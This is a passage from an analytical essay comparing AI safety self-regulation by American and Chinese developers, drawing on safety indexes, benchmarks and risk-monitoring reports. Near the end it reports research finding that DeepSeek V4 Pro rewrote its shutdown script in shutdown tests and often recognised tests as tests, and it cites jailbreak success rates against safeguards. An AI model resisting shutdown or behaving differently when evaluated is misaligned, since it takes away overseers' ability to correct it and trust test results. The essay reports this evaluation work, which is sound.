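Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, society, and market*, studied Chinese laws, standards and company policies on protecting minors and regulating content. They concluded that officials, businesses and social organisations produce the norms together, and they object to attributing everything China does to the government's wish for control.

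Chen and Xu's best example of industry participation is a 2022 guideline on using AI to build internet services for minors. Tencent and Kuaishou helped draft it, along with several universities and a federation of internet organisations. A 2017 change to the law on standards had encouraged associations and businesses to write standards like this one. Chen and Xu also think the 2021 gaming rules came about partly because parents wanted stricter limits on online games.

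Some companies went further than officials required. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin and shut them out between 10pm and 6am. In 2024 a popular video blogger invented a story about finding a Chinese pupil's homework in a Paris restaurant. The police imposed an administrative penalty, but the major platforms hurt the blogger more by permanently banning an account that earned at least 20 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu argue that platforms are often stricter about falsehood than the law because advertisers do not want to appear beside it.

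These examples are evidence that Chinese companies sometimes act without being told to by officials. But ByteDance introduced its limit during the crackdown on technology companies, shortly after a revised law on minors had added a chapter on online protection, so it may have been trying to avoid harsher measures. The platforms that banned the blogger had a commercial reason to do so. Outsiders can't tell in either case whether the companies accepted the norm.

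Chen and Xu's study uses documents to show that companies helped write standards. It does not measure compliance, so it cannot show that these companies followed the standards better than companies that took no part. Officials, parents and advertisers also agreed about protecting children, so these cases may be weak evidence about severe risks, where safety work can delay a product and few customers would notice a missing test.

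### Codes under the threat of law

Firms have more reason to regulate themselves by writing their own codes when they believe that legislation will otherwise follow. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiation as taking place in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that the parties know the state can impose a solution if they fail to agree. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008) applied this idea to codes in the European plastics and paper industries.

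The theory explains the timing of many AI documents. Western developers updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also fits ByteDance's youth limit, so the threat of law works in both political systems.

The threat of law explains why companies sign codes better than it explains what they do afterward. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care partly to hold off regulation, yet members did not cut their pollution faster than other firms. Platforms dropped parts of the disinformation code just as it was about to gain legal force. A company can adopt a code because it fears a law, then promise less when enforcement becomes a real prospect.

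Research on American factories suggests that the type of regulatory pressure affects whether companies keep promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had made such a promise were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with poor records were the least reliable. These findings support frequent inspection more than threatening companies into signing, although AI models are harder to inspect than factories.

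The difference between the EU code and the American pledges is clearest on outside testing. In the White House text, companies promised testing by outside experts, but nobody was named to check that it happened. The EU code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The company must also give evaluators adequate access.

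Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that, as of June 2026, almost no developer yet had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely. OpenAI and Google had signed both the White House commitments and the EU code. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so these findings show how companies responded to a law they knew was coming. Repeating the study in 2027 would better test the effect of enforcement.

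American pledges have weakened where no law required companies to keep them. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic in weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some of them made the promise depend on what competitors do.

### American and Chinese developers on one scale

The index rated nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the subjects they knew best, using public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table also includes scores on AIR, a Stanford benchmark, that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported earlier. AIR tests models on risks named in government regulations and company policies, with a maximum score of 1.

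| Company | Home | Overall index score, July 2026 | Grade for current harms | AIR score, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | 0.74 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | 0.71 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | C- | 0.55 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | C- | 0.79 |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | 0.48 |
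| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not included |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 overall, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Most of the gap comes from subjects where companies earn credit by publishing documents. For example, all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment because reviewers found little material to evaluate.

The gap nearly disappears in the current harms category, which covers benchmark results, privacy, safeguards, incidents and military use. Converted to points, the letter grades average about 1.5 for the American companies and about 1.4 for the Chinese companies. These averages are rough because an F can mean any score below 0.7, but Zhipu and Alibaba clearly did better in this category than Meta and xAI.

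Companies from the same country also differ greatly. Alibaba had a higher AIR score than Google, Meta and xAI, while DeepSeek's was barely half of OpenAI's. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the EU and signed both the Seoul commitments and the GPAI Code.

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, monitors the same industry. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Its risk index combined a model's capabilities in four dangerous areas with how well the model resisted misuse. Over the previous year, the highest recorded index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

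The report also found that risk varied among companies within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low risk index in all four areas. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, cyberattack, biological and chemical risks peaked early, then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. Only the GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

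### Why the scores cannot measure participation

The index can't be used to test whether signing a code makes a company safer, because signing counts toward a company's score. Its indicators include the Seoul commitments, the EU code and whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have raised their scores directly, or companies that are more willing to disclose information may also do more about safety.

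Disclosure habits differ between countries for reasons largely unrelated to how a model behaves. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that self-governance and information-sharing, on which it scores companies, are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also relied less on self-governance because it already had AI regulations. Reviewers for the 2026 index received a guide to Chinese rules to help them account for this difference, but companies still earned marks for publishing information.

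A company's failure to answer a survey can give a misleading picture of its safety work. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but it commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings. This is better evidence of voluntary effort than a signature on a pledge. However, the assessment covers only one model, and it appeared in November, after the 2026 index's cutoff for evidence.

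Zhipu's case shows that raters' findings can be unreliable. The institute credited the company with a published safety framework in November 2025, but its 2026 index lists none, and METR did not count one in December 2025 either. Zhipu's framework is therefore much weaker evidence of voluntary action than the institute's first comparison suggested.

Raters also choose what to measure. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and such risks feature heavily in its index. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* instead scores models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions. In its preliminary results for early 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73 points. Both choices are valid, but a country's companies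 can rank higher or lower depending on what the rater measures, even if they behave the same way.

Whether a company releases its model's weights also matters, because users can run an open model without the developer's guardrails. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails. In tests where the model faced shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Determined jailbreak attempts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. Concordia AI cautions that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, so its behaviour in real use could differ.

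A rater who tests only the guarded service will therefore give DeepSeek a better score than one who tests the downloaded weights. Both results matter because users can choose either option. But the Chinese developers' greater use of open weights is mainly a decision about how to release models, and it would affect their scores whether or not they had helped write any rules.

Open models are also not always more dangerous than closed ones. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was less capable of causing serious harm than the best open and closed models. Semafor reports a British government estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A weaker open model may need fewer safeguards for now, but nobody can recall its weights if that judgement proves wrong.

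Resources also matter, since testing takes staff and computing power, but they cannot explain everything. Meta is far richer than Anthropic and scored half as high in the index.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private and measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both developers signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the GPAI Code, so the fourfold difference must have another cause.

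### Political content and severe risks in China

Chinese companies behave differently depending on the risk, even though the political system is the same. Officials enforce political requirements before launch, and *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the human rights group HRIC, describes how technical standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk. For severe risks, China has mostly relied on guidance and pledges.

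The AIR results fit this difference only loosely. All three Chinese models scored between 0.20 and 0.33 lower on system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks, than on harmful content. OpenAI's model had the opposite pattern, and Anthropic's and Google's had gaps of less than 0.10. But Meta's and xAI's models had gaps of 0.23 and 0.21 even though no Chinese regulator oversees them, and the benchmark does not test loyalty to the Party. Chinese content rules may have contributed to the pattern, but they cannot be the only cause.

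Checks on severe risks are still partly optional. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects to do badly can stay away, so a list of certificates would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

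If the CAC added tests for loss of control or weapons misuse to its filing process, many Chinese companies would probably pass them, as they did the tests on political content. That would make their products safer if the tests were good. It would also remove one of the few areas in which Chinese developers can still show what safety work they do voluntarily.
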